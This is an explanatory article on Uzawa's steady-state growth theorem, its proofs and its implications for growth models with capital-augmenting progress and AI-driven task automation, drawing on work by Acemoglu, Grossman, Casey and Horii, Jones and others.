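# Uzawa's steady-state growth theorem and what it implies for models of AI and economic growth

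## What the theorem says and why it is true

Uzawa's theorem, also called the steady-state growth theorem, comes from a 1961 paper by Hirofumi Uzawa. It identifies which kinds of technical progress allow an economy to grow at a steady rate indefinitely. In the standard model with two inputs, capital and labor, the only kind that does is progress that can be written as if it multiplied the number of workers and left the machines unchanged.

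The restriction is awkward for models of artificial intelligence because AI looks like an improvement in machines. An economist who builds such a model has to reconcile it with the theorem or give up steady growth.

### Inputs, shares and two kinds of progress

A production function is a rule, F, that gives an economy's output Y from its capital K (machines, buildings, software) and its labor L. Better technology changes the rule, so the general form is Y = F(K, L; t), where t is the date. Growth theorists usually assume constant returns to scale, which means that doubling every input doubles output. For example, two bakeries with identical ovens and the same number of bakers each make twice as much bread as one.

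The income from this output goes to workers and owners of capital, and the fraction each group receives is its factor share. Acemoglu (2024), in *Economic Growth Lectures 2-3*, puts labor's share of national income at about two thirds and capital's at about one third.

How the shares move depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which is the percentage change in capital per worker that goes with a 1% change in the wage relative to the cost of using capital. If σ is 0.5 and wages rise by 10% relative to the cost of capital, firms raise capital per worker by about 5%. Labor's share of income rises because firms reduce labor relative to capital by less than its relative price went up. When σ is below one, economists call the inputs gross complements, and when it is above one, gross substitutes. At exactly one, the production function is Cobb-Douglas and the shares stay constant. Grossman,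 Helpman and colleagues (2017), in *Balanced Growth Despite Uzawa*, read most of the evidence as putting σ well below one. They cite a 2008 survey in which Robert Chirinko favored a range of 0.4 to 0.6, though they also list a later estimate above one.

Technology can change F in many ways, and the form Y = F(BK, AL) allows for two simple ones. A rise in A is labor-augmenting progress, which has the same effect as adding workers. For example, if a new filing system lets each clerk handle twice as many claims, an office of 50 clerks works like an office of 100. A rise in B is capital-augmenting progress, which has the same effect as adding machines. For example, a new chip might let one server do the work of two. The labels describe where progress enters the equation, which may not match where the invention is embodied. Groth (2013), in *Balanced growth theorems*, warns against reading labor-augmenting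 progress as progress that comes from the workers.

The last term is the balanced growth path, or steady state, on which output, capital and consumption each grow at a constant rate. For example, an economy is on a balanced growth path if all three grow by 3% a year. The definition does not require the three rates to be equal, but the theorem's first result is that they must be.

### Why economists wanted balanced growth

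Economists built models with steady growth partly because the algebra was convenient and partly to match a set of facts. In 1961, the year of Uzawa's paper, the economist Nicholas Kaldor published a list of "stylized facts" that he thought a growth model should start from. On his list, output per worker grows at a steady rate, while the rate of profit, the ratio of capital to output and the split of income between profits and wages show no lasting trend. Capital per worker therefore keeps rising too.

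*Growth and the Kaldor Facts* (Herrendorf, Rogerson and Valentinyi, 2019) points out that Kaldor presented no systematic data for his list, which he distilled from other people's work on the world before 1950. The paper checks the list against postwar American and British data and finds that it mostly holds. American capital has stayed around 2.9 times annual output, and labor's share in the corporate sector around 68%. But growth per worker has slowed in both countries since the 1970s, British capital has risen relative to output, mainly because of house prices, and the American labor share has fallen since 1990. Grossman and colleagues date that fall from about 2000 and leave open whether it will last. They also repeat the finding that American output per person has grown by about 2% a year for nearly 150 years, which is the main reason steady growth is an attractive assumption.

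So Kaldor's facts are approximate, and the one about labor's share is less certain than it was. The theorem doesn't depend on them, because it only establishes that progress takes a certain form if growth is balanced. Kaldor's list explains why so many economists wanted that condition to hold.

### What Uzawa proved in 1961

Uzawa's paper, *Neutral Inventions and the Stability of Growth Equilibrium*, was mainly about a slightly different topic, the economist Roy Harrod's definition of "neutral" progress. Harrod called progress neutral if it leaves capital's share of income unchanged as long as the interest rate stays the same. Joan Robinson had analyzed the idea with diagrams in 1938. Uzawa proved that progress is Harrod-neutral exactly when it is labor-augmenting, and economists now use the two terms interchangeably.

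One direction of this equivalence is easy to show. If Y = F(K, AL), the return on an extra machine depends only on the ratio of machines to effective workers, K/AL. A given interest rate therefore fixes that ratio, and with it the capital-output ratio and capital's share of income, however much A rises. It is harder to show that no other form of progress has this property.

Jones and Scrimgeour (2004), in *The Steady-State Growth Theorem*, could not find a clear statement of the theorem in Uzawa's 1961 paper, and Casey and Horii (2023), in *A Generalized Uzawa Growth Theorem*, found no clear statement or proof there. Jones and Scrimgeour have no doubt that Uzawa proved the theorem, but he left out the link from neutrality to steady growth, which they call a small and well-known step. On a balanced path with constant factor shares, the return on capital is also constant, because it equals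 capital's share times the ratio of output to capital. Technical progress along the path therefore fits Harrod's definition of neutrality, and Uzawa's equivalence result implies that it is labor-augmenting.

The closest result Jones and Scrimgeour found elsewhere was in a 1995 textbook by Robert Barro and Xavier Sala-i-Martin. It covered only technological progress of the form F(BK, AL), with A and B growing at constant rates, so it did not rule out steady growth with progress that multiplies neither input.

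### The theorem and Schlicht's proof

Schlicht (2006), in *A Variant of Uzawa's Theorem*, closed that door with a proof that takes about a page. His assumptions are these:

- Output comes from capital and labor under constant returns, Y = F(K, L; t), and F may change over time in any way at all.
- Labor grows at a constant rate n.
- Capital accumulates from saved output. Its change over time is dK/dt = Y − C − δK, where C is consumption and δ is the rate at which capital wears out.

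Now suppose that output, capital and consumption grow at constant rates y, k and c. Then y = k, and output at every date is

Y = F(K, AL; 0), with A growing at the rate y − n.

The zero means that the production function of the starting date reproduces the economy's output at every later date on the path, and the only change needed is that each worker counts as a growing number of workers.

The first part of the proof concerns capital alone. Since capital grows at rate k, its change over time is kK, and the accumulation equation becomes (k + δ)K = Y − C. Write each quantity as its starting value times an exponential and divide through by e^(kt):

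(k + δ)K₀ = Y₀e^((y−k)t) − C₀e^((c−k)t).

The left side is a constant, so the right side cannot change over time either. Setting its rate of change to zero gives

(y − k)Y₀e^((y−k)t) = (c − k)C₀e^((c−k)t)

at every date. Either both sides are zero, in which case y = k = c and this part is done, or the two exponentials grow at the same rate, in which case y = c. If y = c, the equation reduces to (y − k)(Y₀ − C₀) = 0. So y = k here too, unless the economy consumes everything it makes. Schlicht dismisses that last case on the ground that such an economy would have no capital. Strictly, it could still have an old stock that wears away at the rate δ while output grows at some other rate, a case that Groth works through, so the theorem needs the further condition that the economy always saves something.

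For example, suppose an economy has output of 100 growing at 3% a year, capital of 300, and depreciation of 5%. If capital also grows at 3%, investment must be 8% of 300, or 24. That leaves 76 for consumption, and output, capital, investment and consumption can all grow at 3% forever. If capital grew at 4% instead, investment would start at 27 and grow faster than output, taking up all of it after about 130 years. If capital grew at only 2%, investment would shrink relative to output, and consumption growth would not be constant, starting near 3.3% and falling toward 3%.

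This step is older than Schlicht's note. Groth traces the proof to Henry Wan, who gave it in 1971 for an economy with a fixed saving rate. *From Balanced Growth to Innovation Cycles* (2026) proves the same case by contradiction. If capital grew faster than output, investment would fall relative to the capital stock until capital was shrinking at the rate of depreciation. If output grew faster than capital, capital's growth rate would rise without limit. Both cases contradict a constant growth rate. Nothing so far has relied on constant returns or any assumption about markets.

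Constant returns do the work in the second part. At the starting date, Y₀ = F(K₀, L₀; 0). By date t output has grown by the factor e^(yt). Multiply both inputs by that factor, and under constant returns the old production function gives exactly the new output:

Y = F(K₀e^(yt), L₀e^(yt); 0).

The capital term equals the capital stock at date t, because capital has grown at the same rate as output. The labor term has also grown at rate y, but the labor force has grown only at rate n, so the labor term equals the labor force times e^((y−n)t). This multiplier is A, which completes the proof.

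With output growing at 3% and population at 1%, A grows at 2%. If the economy above starts with 50 million workers, then after about 23 years output has doubled to 200 and capital to 600, but there are only 63 million workers. The original technology would have needed 600 of capital and 100 million workers to produce 200, so each worker now does the work of about 1.6 original workers.

Groth also proves a converse. If technology has the labor-augmenting form and A grows at a constant rate, a balanced path exists for any ratio of capital to output that the technology permits, provided the ratio does not require saving all of output. The required saving rate is that ratio times the sum of the growth rate of A, population growth and depreciation. In the example this is 3 times 8%, or 24%, the same 24 out of 100 as before.

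### Why the adjustment falls on labor

The two inputs have different origins. Capital consists of saved output and so, in Groth's phrase, "inherits the trend in output". Labor does not, since the economy does not make workers out of its savings. Groth brings out the consequence by dividing the production function through by Y:

1 = F(K/Y, L/Y; t).

On a balanced path K/Y is constant. As technology improves, producing one unit of output must take less of some input, and because K/Y is fixed, only labor per unit of output, L/Y, can fall. Even if the improvement was in the machines, it has to appear as a fall in L/Y, which is the same as a rise in output per worker.

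Grossman and colleagues use growth accounting to show what goes wrong if B rises. Output growth is an average of the growth of effective capital, BK, and effective labor, AL, weighted by their factor shares. If B grows by 1% a year in the example, effective capital grows at 4%, because capital itself must still grow at 3%. With shares of one third and two thirds, effective labor then has to grow at 2.5% for output to grow at 3%. Output growth stays close to 3% for a year or two. But effective capital is growing faster than effective labor, so if σ is below one, capital's share of income falls. The weights shift toward the slower-growing input, and output growth slips below 3%. B therefore has to be constant, except with a Cobb-Douglas function, whose weights are fixed, and in some models with more than two inputs.

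When technical progress is written as labor-augmenting, the 2% growth of A includes both technology's direct contribution to output growth and the contribution of the capital accumulation it causes. Russell's *On Harrod Neutral Technical Change. Uzawa Revisited* (2011) derives the theorem from growth accounting. In its equations, the growth rate of A equals technology's direct contribution divided by labor's share. If labor's share is two thirds, technology directly contributes 1.33 percentage points. The other 0.67 comes from capital per worker, which keeps rising because better technology raises the output from which the economy saves.

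### Two sets of assumptions

Jones and Scrimgeour's 2004 proof uses factor shares and requires additional assumptions. They assume that the production function has diminishing returns to each input and that factor shares are constant and nonzero along the path. They require nonzero shares mainly to exclude models in which output depends on capital alone.

Jones and Scrimgeour write output per worker as a function of the capital-output ratio and the date. A 1% rise in that ratio raises output per worker by a percentage equal to capital's share divided by labor's share. Economists knew this rule from the Cobb-Douglas case, and Jones and Scrimgeour show that it holds generally. If the shares do not change over time, neither does this response, and the function splits into two factors. One factor, A, depends only on the date, and the other depends only on the capital-output ratio. Output per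 worker and capital per worker then both grow in step with A, which makes technical progress labor-augmenting. On this account, progress has to be labor-augmenting to keep capital's share constant. The split is a little delicate because it requires the response to stay constant over time across a range of capital-output ratios, and a single balanced path has only one such ratio.

Schlicht's proof needs no assumptions about how markets pay capital and labor or how households decide what to save. It derives a constant saving rate instead of assuming one. The published version of *A New Proof of Uzawa's Steady-State Growth Theorem* (Jones and Scrimgeour, 2008) presents Schlicht's argument and calls it "new" and "elegant".

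Casey and Horii point out that Schlicht's proof guarantees only that F(K, AL; 0) gives the right level of output on one particular path. It does not establish how output changes if capital or labor departs from that path, so it does not guarantee the right marginal products, which economists need to work out wages and the return on capital. Casey and Horii show that the marginal products are also right if factor shares are constant along the path, an assumption Schlicht had dropped. If the true elasticity of substitution between capital and labor is also constant, the representation has the correct σ.

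Neither proof explains why inventors would choose to make technology labor-augmenting. *Samuelson and the Factor Bias of Technological Change* recounts that it was easy to show that Kaldor's constant capital-output ratio implied labor-augmenting progress, but hard to say what ensured such progress if entrepreneurs could choose to improve either input. Acemoglu tells his students that the theorem is "a distressing result". Russell doubts that it describes any real economy, because for reasonable parameter values the approach to a steady state can take longer than the remaining lifetime of everyone alive at the start. Schlicht argues that the theorem makes steady growth a singular and therefore highly improbable case. He recalls that around 1970 many theorists, including him, abandoned growth theory because they would not build on "such shaky foundations".

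## Where the theorem stops, and how better machines fit with it

Machines have plainly kept improving while American growth has been fairly steady. The theorem is easily misread as ruling this out, but whether it allows both depends on how better machines affect the division of income.

### What a rising B does to factor shares

If the elasticity of substitution is the same at every mix of inputs, the production function takes the form

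Y = [α(BK)^((σ−1)/σ) + (1 − α)(AL)^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1)),

where α is a fixed weight between zero and one. When capital earns its marginal product, meaning the extra output from one more unit of it,

capital's share = α(BK/Y)^((σ−1)/σ).

Suppose capital starts with 35% of income, K/Y stays fixed, as it must on a balanced path, and B grows by 1% a year. After 50 years B is 1.64 times its starting value. If σ is 0.5, the exponent is −1 and capital's share falls to about 21%. Workers can't make good use of all the effective machines, so the return on each unit of effective capital falls proportionally more than the number of units rises. If σ is 2, the exponent is one half and capital's share rises to about 45%, because machines replace workers easily and the return falls much less.

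Output can still grow steadily while this happens, but only if A makes up the difference exactly. If σ is again 0.5, with output and capital growing at 3% a year and labor at 1%, A's growth rate would have to start at about 1.5% a year and rise gradually toward 2%.

Cobb-Douglas escapes because the exponent is zero when σ is one, so capital's share stays at α whatever B does. The function is then Y = (BK)^α(AL)^(1−α), which rearranges to

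Y = K^α(A′L)^(1−α), with A′ = A × B^(α/(1−α)).

B is now part of A′, the term that multiplies labor. Irmen (2013), in *A Generalized Steady-State Growth Theorem*, gives the growth rate of A′ as the growth rate of A plus α/(1−α) times that of B. With α at one third, 1% growth in B raises A′ as much as 0.5% growth in A. Cobb-Douglas is therefore an exception to the rule that B must be constant, but it still satisfies the theorem.

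### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem assumes balanced growth, so it does not limit B in an economy where growth is accelerating or capital is growing faster than output.

The example with σ of 0.5 shows that Casey and Horii's warning about marginal products can be important even on a balanced path. Output, capital and consumption all grow at 3%, so Schlicht's proof applies, and a formula with unchanged machines and 2% labor-augmenting progress gives the correct output in every year. But that formula keeps capital's share at 35%, while the true share falls to 21% after 50 years. If capital is three times output, the formula's return on capital (before depreciation) is 11.7%, while the true return by then is about 7.1%, so using the formula to predict investment would give badly wrong results.

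Casey and Horii also point out that the theorem does not prove that the labor-augmenting formula is the only one that fits. Under Cobb-Douglas, many combinations of growth in A and B fit the same path equally well.

The rule that B must be constant depends on capital accumulation, as Irmen shows by removing accumulation from the model. If an economy consumed everything it made, its capital would shrink by, say, 5% a year as machines wore out. For output to grow at 3%, B would then have to grow at 8% so that effective capital grew as fast as output. Irmen also extends the theorem to economies that must spend part of their output on research to make progress, and shows that steady progress still has to be labor-augmenting.

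### The puzzle of cheaper machines

American prices suggest that B has been rising for a long time. Grossman and colleagues report that the price of investment goods relative to consumption goods fell 2.0% a year between 1947 and 2013, and that the relative price of equipment fell 3.8% a year. At those rates, investment goods ended the period at about a quarter of their original relative price and equipment at about 8%. Casey and Horii use price indexes from the national accounts and find a slower fall in investment prices, 0.80% a year from 1960 to 2020.

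A falling price counts as capital-augmenting progress because capital comes from saved output. If $1,000 of saving buys more computing power every year, then $1,000 worth of capital does more work every year, which is a rise in B when K is measured by its value in output.

If σ is 0.6 and the value of capital stays constant relative to output, the formula implies that capital's share would have fallen from 35% to about 25% over the 60 years that Casey and Horii cover, or to about 15% over Grossman and colleagues' 66 years. In fact, capital's and labor's shares were roughly stable until labor's began to fall. Economists therefore have to explain how falling machine prices, σ below one and steady growth can all be true, or give up one of the three.

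### Research directed at labor

*Labor- and Capital-Augmenting Technical Change* (Acemoglu 2003) starts from the fact that firms choose what to invent. In its model, scientists develop new goods made by labor, which raise A, and new goods made by capital, which raise B.

The profit from one more labor-made good is proportional to the total wage bill divided by the number of such goods, because they all share the same workforce. But scientists also build on earlier discoveries, so the more labor-made goods exist, the faster they invent new ones. These two effects cancel, so the reward for labor-side research is proportional to total wages. By the same logic, the reward for capital-side research is proportional to capital's total income, so the division of research between the two sides depends on their shares of income.

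When σ is below one, this process corrects itself. If capital's share is too high, scientists move toward capital-made goods, B rises, and capital's share falls again. In the long run, scientists do just enough capital-side research to replace obsolete goods, so B stays constant while A keeps growing. A and B differ in this way because the economy can accumulate capital but not labor. When σ is above one, a high capital share attracts research that raises that share further. The economy then leaves the balanced path, and either all research goes to capital and growth becomes explosive, or consumption grows faster than capital.

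Acemoglu's model has an advantage over simply assuming that progress is labor-augmenting. Labor's share in the United States and France had shown no trend over about 80 years, despite large changes in taxes and labor market rules, and the model offers an explanation. In it, a tax on capital income reduces capital per worker, but it also prompts research that raises B until the shares return to where they were.

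It also needs the strong assumption that labor-side discoveries help later labor-side research more than they help capital-side research. Acemoglu finds that no balanced path exists if every discovery helps both kinds of research equally, or if research uses output instead of scientists. He knew of no direct test of the assumption. Patent citations show that inventors often build on work in their own industry, but they don't show whether an invention augmented labor or capital.

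Acemoglu's model does not adequately explain the price puzzle. Grossman and colleagues object that it explains why capital-augmenting progress would be absent, when the fall in equipment prices is evidence that it is present. B can rise in the model while the economy approaches its balanced path, but then the whole postwar period has to count as a transition, which makes its steady growth hard to explain. Acemoglu suggests that computers and electricity mostly expanded what workers could do, which would put them under A. He may be right about their uses, but the fall in equipment prices would still need explaining.

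### Cobb-Douglas in the long run

Charles Jones proposed in 2005 that σ is low for any given technique but equals one once firms have time to change techniques. In a simple version of his argument, each technique uses machines and workers in fixed proportions, and inventors discover techniques at random. The chance that a new technique's output per worker exceeds A is proportional to A^(−p), and the chance that its output per machine exceeds B is proportional to B^(−q). These are Pareto distributions, so very good techniques are rare but always possible.

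If the two draws are independent, the chances multiply. Out of N techniques, the number that beat both A and B is then proportional to N × A^(−p) × B^(−q). The best available techniques lie roughly where this number is one, so A^p × B^q = N. With fixed proportions, A is Y/L and B is Y/K. Substituting these gives

Y^(p+q) = N × L^p × K^q,

which is a Cobb-Douglas function with an exponent of q/(p+q) on capital. If machines become cheaper, firms move to techniques that use more of them per unit of output, and the shares do not change.

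The result depends on the two draws being independent. Growiec (2006), in *A New Class of Production Functions*, lets them depend on each other and derives a wider class of functions that includes Cobb-Douglas and functions with other constant values of σ. Jones's case would be stronger with a good reason to expect independence, because techniques that save labor may well tend to use more machinery.

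León-Ledesma and Satchi (2015), in *Appropriate Technology and the Labour Share*, reach a similar result with a model in which firms choose from a set of technologies and switching is costly. Capital and labor are complements in the short run, yet growth stays balanced even if machines become cheaper forever. The theorem concerns only the long-run elasticity, so low short-run estimates do not count against either theory. However, Casey and Horii read the long-run estimates, including those in Chirinko's survey, as below one too. One could reply that techniques turn over more slowly than these studies can detect, but that makes the theory hard to test.

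### Schooling that keeps up with machines

Americans have spent more and more years in school for over a century. Grossman and colleagues ask whether this could offset the improvement in machines, and find that it cannot if schooling simply turns each worker into more units of labor, as models of education usually assume. Output then depends on effective capital and one combined measure of human capital. These two inputs face the same restriction as before, so B must still be constant unless σ is one.

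Their solution requires growth in capital to raise the value of schooling by proportionally more than it raises the value of raw labor. For example, a hospital that buys more scanners may gain more from training its staff than from hiring extra untrained staff. In their formula,

Y = F(D^a × BK, D^(−b) × AL),

where D is the fraction of people's potential labor left for production after schooling, a is positive and b is above one. As machines improve, people choose more schooling and D falls. The capital term shrinks by just enough to cancel the rise in B (including the effect of cheaper machines), and capital's share stays constant.

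When people choose schooling optimally, output behaves like a Cobb-Douglas function of capital and population, even though σ is below one at any given level of schooling. A 1% rise in B therefore adds as much to growth as it would under Cobb-Douglas. Casey and Horii observe that capital's overall productivity does not rise in this setup, because schooling offsets the improvement.

That cancellation must be exact. Grossman and colleagues prove that balanced growth with a rising B essentially requires their formula, and concede that "knife-edge restrictions are required". In the version where schooling takes time away from work, the part of life spent working must also keep shrinking at a constant rate. Rising education may well have held up capital's share during the twentieth century, but it is a less convincing basis for indefinite growth.

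### Land and energy as a third input

Casey and Horii drop the assumption that capital and labor are the only inputs. Land and energy earn about 9% of American income, and the economy cannot build up land by saving. Suppose capital combines with these resources, X, in a Cobb-Douglas bundle, and the bundle then combines with labor:

Y = F((BK)^α(ZX)^(1−α), AL).

Here Z is resource-augmenting technology and α is capital's weight in the bundle. The elasticity of substitution is one between capital and resources but can be well below one between capital and labor.

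On a balanced path the whole bundle has to grow as fast as output. Capital already does, but land and energy usually grow more slowly and hold the bundle back. A rising B can fill the gap:

growth of B = ((1 − α)/α) × (growth of output − growth of ZX).

In Casey and Horii's calibration to American data, α is 0.76, output grows at 2.95% a year, and effective resources grow at 0.42%. B therefore has to grow at 0.80%, which matches their price data. They chose the growth rate of Z to produce this match, so it doesn't test the theory.

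With a share of only 9%, the formula also implies that if B grew at 2.0% a year, the rate at which investment prices fell in the series that Grossman and colleagues use, Z would have to decline by almost 4% a year. It is hard to believe that land and energy are becoming less productive that quickly. This solution therefore works only if the slower price decline is correct.

It also depends on an elasticity that economists have not measured well, and Casey and Horii call the evidence inconclusive. For energy, they cite a review that found long-run values close to one in North America and around 0.8 in Europe. Another study found values near one when it grouped the inputs in the relevant way, but other groupings fitted its data better. For land, most of the estimates near one come from housing, which may not represent the whole economy.

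One testable prediction of the model is that labor's share stays constant while B follows its trend and moves when B departs from it. As predicted, labor's share was low in the early 1980s, when investment prices were above trend. The model accounts for the swings in labor's share from 1960 to 2000 but not for its fall afterward, when investment prices were close to trend.

If no input has a unit elasticity with capital, Casey and Horii would question whether a single production function can describe the whole economy. A price index for investment combines new kinds of equipment with older kinds whose prices behave differently. One alternative is to divide production into tasks, as Jones and Liu do in *A Framework for Economic Growth with Capital-Embodied Technical Change*. In their model, machines improve at the tasks they already do and take over more tasks from workers.

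### Is balanced growth a coincidence?

Each of these answers needs a condition to hold exactly, whether a unit elasticity, a particular effect of schooling or a particular pattern in research. This gives some support to Schlicht's objection that steady growth is improbable.

Directed research provides a reply, because it can move an economy toward a special outcome from a different starting point, so reaching that outcome need not be a coincidence. In Acemoglu's model, economies near the balanced path converge to it when σ is below one. Casey and Horii's *Endogenous Capital-Augmenting Technological Change* goes further, with a three-input model that reaches balanced growth from any starting point while B keeps rising. If B grows too slowly, the bundle of capital and resources becomes scarce, and firms do more research on capital.

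Schlicht had anticipated this reply. He argues that theories of directed research work only if the menu of possible inventions stays the same for decades or even centuries, which he finds less likely than labor-augmenting progress itself. If the menu can change, an economist could fit the theory to any history by choosing the right changes.

His objection is strong against treating balanced growth as a law, but weaker against using it to describe the past, because America has grown fairly steadily for a long time. Directed research is a plausible explanation for that steady growth, but it doesn't guarantee that growth will stay steady if a new technology changes how research works or how easily machines replace workers.

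## How automating tasks can keep or break balanced growth

A rise in B represents machines getting better at the tasks they already do. Task models describe how automation also gives machines new tasks. In these models, producing output requires many tasks, and people do each one until a machine takes it over. The share of tasks that machines do is β.

### Zeira's model and new tasks

The economist Joseph Zeira published an early model of this kind in 1998. In the simplified form used by Aghion, Jones and Jones (2017), in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, the tasks combine in a Cobb-Douglas function:

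Y = M × K^β × L^(1−β),

where M is general productivity. If all tasks are equally important, capital's share of income equals the share of tasks that machines do. With a constant saving rate, output per worker grows in the long run at the growth rate of M divided by (1 − β). As in Russell's growth accounting, the division adds the effect of capital accumulation, which is larger when machines can do more of the tasks.

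Suppose M grows at 1% a year. With a third of tasks automated, output per worker grows at 1.5% and capital earns a third of income. With two thirds automated, growth is 3% and capital earns two thirds. Growth is balanced as long as the automated share β stays fixed, as the theorem allows under Cobb-Douglas. But automation has been going on since the Industrial Revolution, so under this model growth and capital's share should both have kept rising, and Kaldor's facts include neither trend.

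Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo offered one way for growth to stay balanced as machines take over tasks. In their model, research can automate old tasks or invent new ones for people to do. If new tasks appear as fast as machines take over old ones, β stays constant, and the growth rate and capital's share can stay constant too.

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, prefer to treat inventions as new ways of doing old tasks rather than as new tasks. If tasks are gross complements, adding a task can reduce output, because the economy then has one more task it cannot do without. Farmers, for example, have always tilled the soil, first by hand, then with an ox and plow, and now with a GPS-guided tractor. They also tried a version of the model with new goods that need new tasks, and it made many of the same predictions.

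### Why automation raises A and lowers B

Aghion and colleagues keep the list of tasks fixed, and σ now measures how easily one task can replace another. They assume the tasks are gross complements (σ < 1), so automating one task doesn't remove the need for the others, just as a restaurant with free dishwashing still needs cooks.

Spread capital evenly over the automated tasks and labor evenly over the rest. Each automated task gets K/β of capital, and each remaining task gets L/(1−β) of labor:

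Y = [β(K/β)^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−β)(L/(1−β))^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1)).

Collecting the β terms turns this into Y = F(BK, AL), with

B = β^(−1/(1−σ)) and A = (1−β)^(−1/(1−σ)).

When σ is below one, both exponents are negative, so more automation raises A and lowers B. One would expect automation to raise B, because it gives machines more tasks.

For example, an economy might have ten equally important tasks, 300 machines, 100 workers and σ of 0.5. If machines do five of the tasks, each of those has 60 machines and each of the others has 20 workers. When machines take over a sixth task, there are 50 machines on each of their six tasks and 25 workers on each of the other four. In the formula, A rises by 56% and B falls by 31%. Output rises by 19% because the economy had plenty of machines per task and was short of workers.

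Automation raises output only when machines are the more plentiful input in this sense. If tasks were gross substitutes, the effects on A and B would reverse.

Capital's share of income rises from 25% to 43% in the example, but saving can bring it back down by adding machines. More machines make the automated tasks cheaper, and because tasks are complements, spending on them falls as a share of income. Returning capital's share to 25% would take 675 machines. Aghion and colleagues connect this to William Baumol's "cost disease", in which industries with fast productivity growth shrink as a share of the economy while slow ones, such as many services, expand. Capital's share depends on whether automation or capital accumulation is faster.

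### A balanced path toward full automation

Trammell and Korinek (2023) point out in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* that lasting growth needs labor-augmenting progress while capital and labor are complements. Automation can supply this progress. If firms automate a constant fraction of the remaining tasks each year, 1 − β shrinks at a constant rate and A grows at a constant rate. As β approaches one, B falls toward one. In the limit, progress is therefore purely labor-augmenting, as the theorem requires.

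Aghion and colleagues simulate such a path. The numbers that follow are not theirs, but they come from putting illustrative values into the chapter's formulas. Let σ be 0.5 and the workforce constant, and let firms automate 1% of the remaining tasks a year. A then grows at 2%, and output growth tends to 2% as well. If the economy saves 21% of output and 5% of capital wears out each year, the capital-output ratio tends to 0.21/(0.02 + 0.05), or 3. Capital's share tends to

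(K/Y)^((σ−1)/σ) = 3^(−1) = 1/3.

Labor keeps two thirds of income while doing a vanishing fraction of the tasks, because those tasks remain essential and expensive.

The economy approaches balanced growth slowly. If no tasks are automated at the start, machines do half of them after about 70 years and 90% after about 230. When machines do half the tasks, B is still falling by 2% a year, so growth is not yet balanced.

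Faster automation raises both growth and capital's share:

| Remaining tasks automated each year | Long-run growth | Capital's share |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2% | 33% |
| 2% | 4% | 43% |
| 4% | 8% | 62% |
| 8% | 16% | 100% |

Above 8%, the economy can't save fast enough to equip the newly automated tasks, so capital limits output. Capital's share tends to one, and output becomes proportional to capital alone, as in an AK model (here, Y = BK). Growth then equals the saving rate minus depreciation, or 16%, however fast automation proceeds. Aghion and colleagues mention this case in a footnote and credit Restrepo with working it out.

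### When the machines improve too

The balanced path is seriously limited because it requires automation to be the only kind of progress. If M also rises, it raises B along with A, and the theorem rules out balanced growth. But machines do improve after they take over a task, and Aghion and colleagues list the plow, the tractor, the combine harvester and GPS as examples.

They suggest one repair, which is for progress other than automation to improve only machines, at exactly the rate at which automation lowers B. The two effects then cancel, and only A grows. They admit that this looks like a "knife-edge" result, but they point to the schooling model of Grossman and colleagues, where people's choices produce a similar cancellation.

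A constant capital share is not enough for balance. In another of their simulations, M grows at 2% a year and automation proceeds at just the pace that keeps capital's share constant for 150 years. Growth accelerates throughout. With constant shares and a constant workforce, the model implies that

growth of output = growth of M + β × growth of capital,

and β keeps rising. If capital kept pace with output, growth would be 2% divided by (1 − β), which is Zeira's formula again. That gives 3% with a third of tasks automated and 6% with two thirds. The simulation gets rid of the rising capital share in Zeira's model but keeps the rising growth rate.

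A third simulation alternates 30 years of automation with 30 years of none. It can produce a period of slow growth and a high capital share, which Aghion and colleagues consider at least superficially similar to recent American experience.

Benjamin Jones and Xiaojie Liu built their 2024 model around the offset between automation and better machines. In it,

capital's share = β/Z,

where Z is an index of how productive machines are at the tasks they do. Automation raises β and better machines raise Z. If both rise by the same percentage, capital's share stays constant, and growth can be balanced long before automation is complete.

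But β can't exceed one, so Z can't exceed three if capital's share stays at one third. If machines already do two thirds of tasks, Z is two and can rise by only 50%. This seems to rule out a model in which machines keep improving forever, since Z would eventually exceed three if it grew at any constant positive rate.

Z can level off even while every existing machine keeps improving, because Z is an average over a changing set of tasks. As wages rise, firms find it worthwhile to automate tasks at which machines are less productive, and adding these tasks lowers the average. This fits Jones and Liu's estimates, which, according to Jones and Tonetti, show that average machine productivity in manufacturing has grown little since 1960.

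The offset can last. For example, suppose σ is 0.5, capital earns a third of income and the return on capital is constant. If machines become 4% better each year at their existing tasks, the cost of those tasks falls by 4% and their share of spending falls by 2%. This lowers capital's share of national income by about 0.67 percentage points. If firms also automate 1% of the remaining tasks each year, each at the point where a machine costs the same as a worker, about 0.67 points move from labor to capital. Capital's share therefore stays at one third, and A grows by 2% a year.

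The two rates don't have to match exactly, either. If machines improved by 6% a year and automation continued at 1%, capital's share would fall and settle at 25%. The special condition is now that the rate of automation stays constant, which depends on how good machines are at the tasks people still do. The fraction of tasks at which machines fall below a given productivity has to shrink as a fixed power of that productivity. This is close to the Pareto assumption that Charles Jones used to justify a Cobb-Douglas function, and there are similar reasons to doubt it.

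### The American record since 1950

Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti have tried to measure these forces in American data. Their accounts for private business cover 1950 to 2023, when total factor productivity (the part of output that the quantities of capital and labor don't explain) grew by 1.2% a year. They calculate A from output per unit of labor, adjusted for changes in labor's share, and choose B so that the growth accounts add up. In the March 2026 version, A grew by 2.3% a year and B fell by 1.0%. In the January version, A grew by 2.4% and B fell by 1.2%. The estimates changed mainly because they lowered σ from 0.5 to 0.3. They call the paper preliminary, so the figures may change again.

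We would expect B to fall when automation spreads capital over more tasks. But the theorem requires a constant B for balanced growth, and American growth has been roughly balanced. The way statisticians measure capital probably explains part of this discrepancy. Capital in the theorem is valued in units of output. The Bureau of Labor Statistics, which supplies the data, measures capital services, using price indexes that adjust for the quality of computers and some other equipment. When computers improve but cost the same, the statistics record more capital. Measured capital can then grow faster than output even though the value of capital grows only as fast as output, and B per measured unit falls.

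Adding back the fall in the relative price of investment goods gives a rough conversion. With Casey and Horii's figure of 0.80% a year, B is nearly constant, falling by only 0.2% a year. With the 2.0% that Grossman and colleagues report, B rises by 1.0% a year and the price puzzle returns. Casey and Horii's figure is the better match because it also comes from the national accounts, but the periods and the mix of assets differ, so the agreement could be partly luck.

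The task model also makes it clearer whether a better computer raises A or B. Jones and Tonetti count it as an improvement in machines at the tasks computers already do. It doesn't make a worker better at any task done by labor alone, though it can raise the worker's wage because the tasks are complements. In this model, A rises when computers take over more tasks. Acemoglu, by contrast, suggests that computers mostly belong under A.

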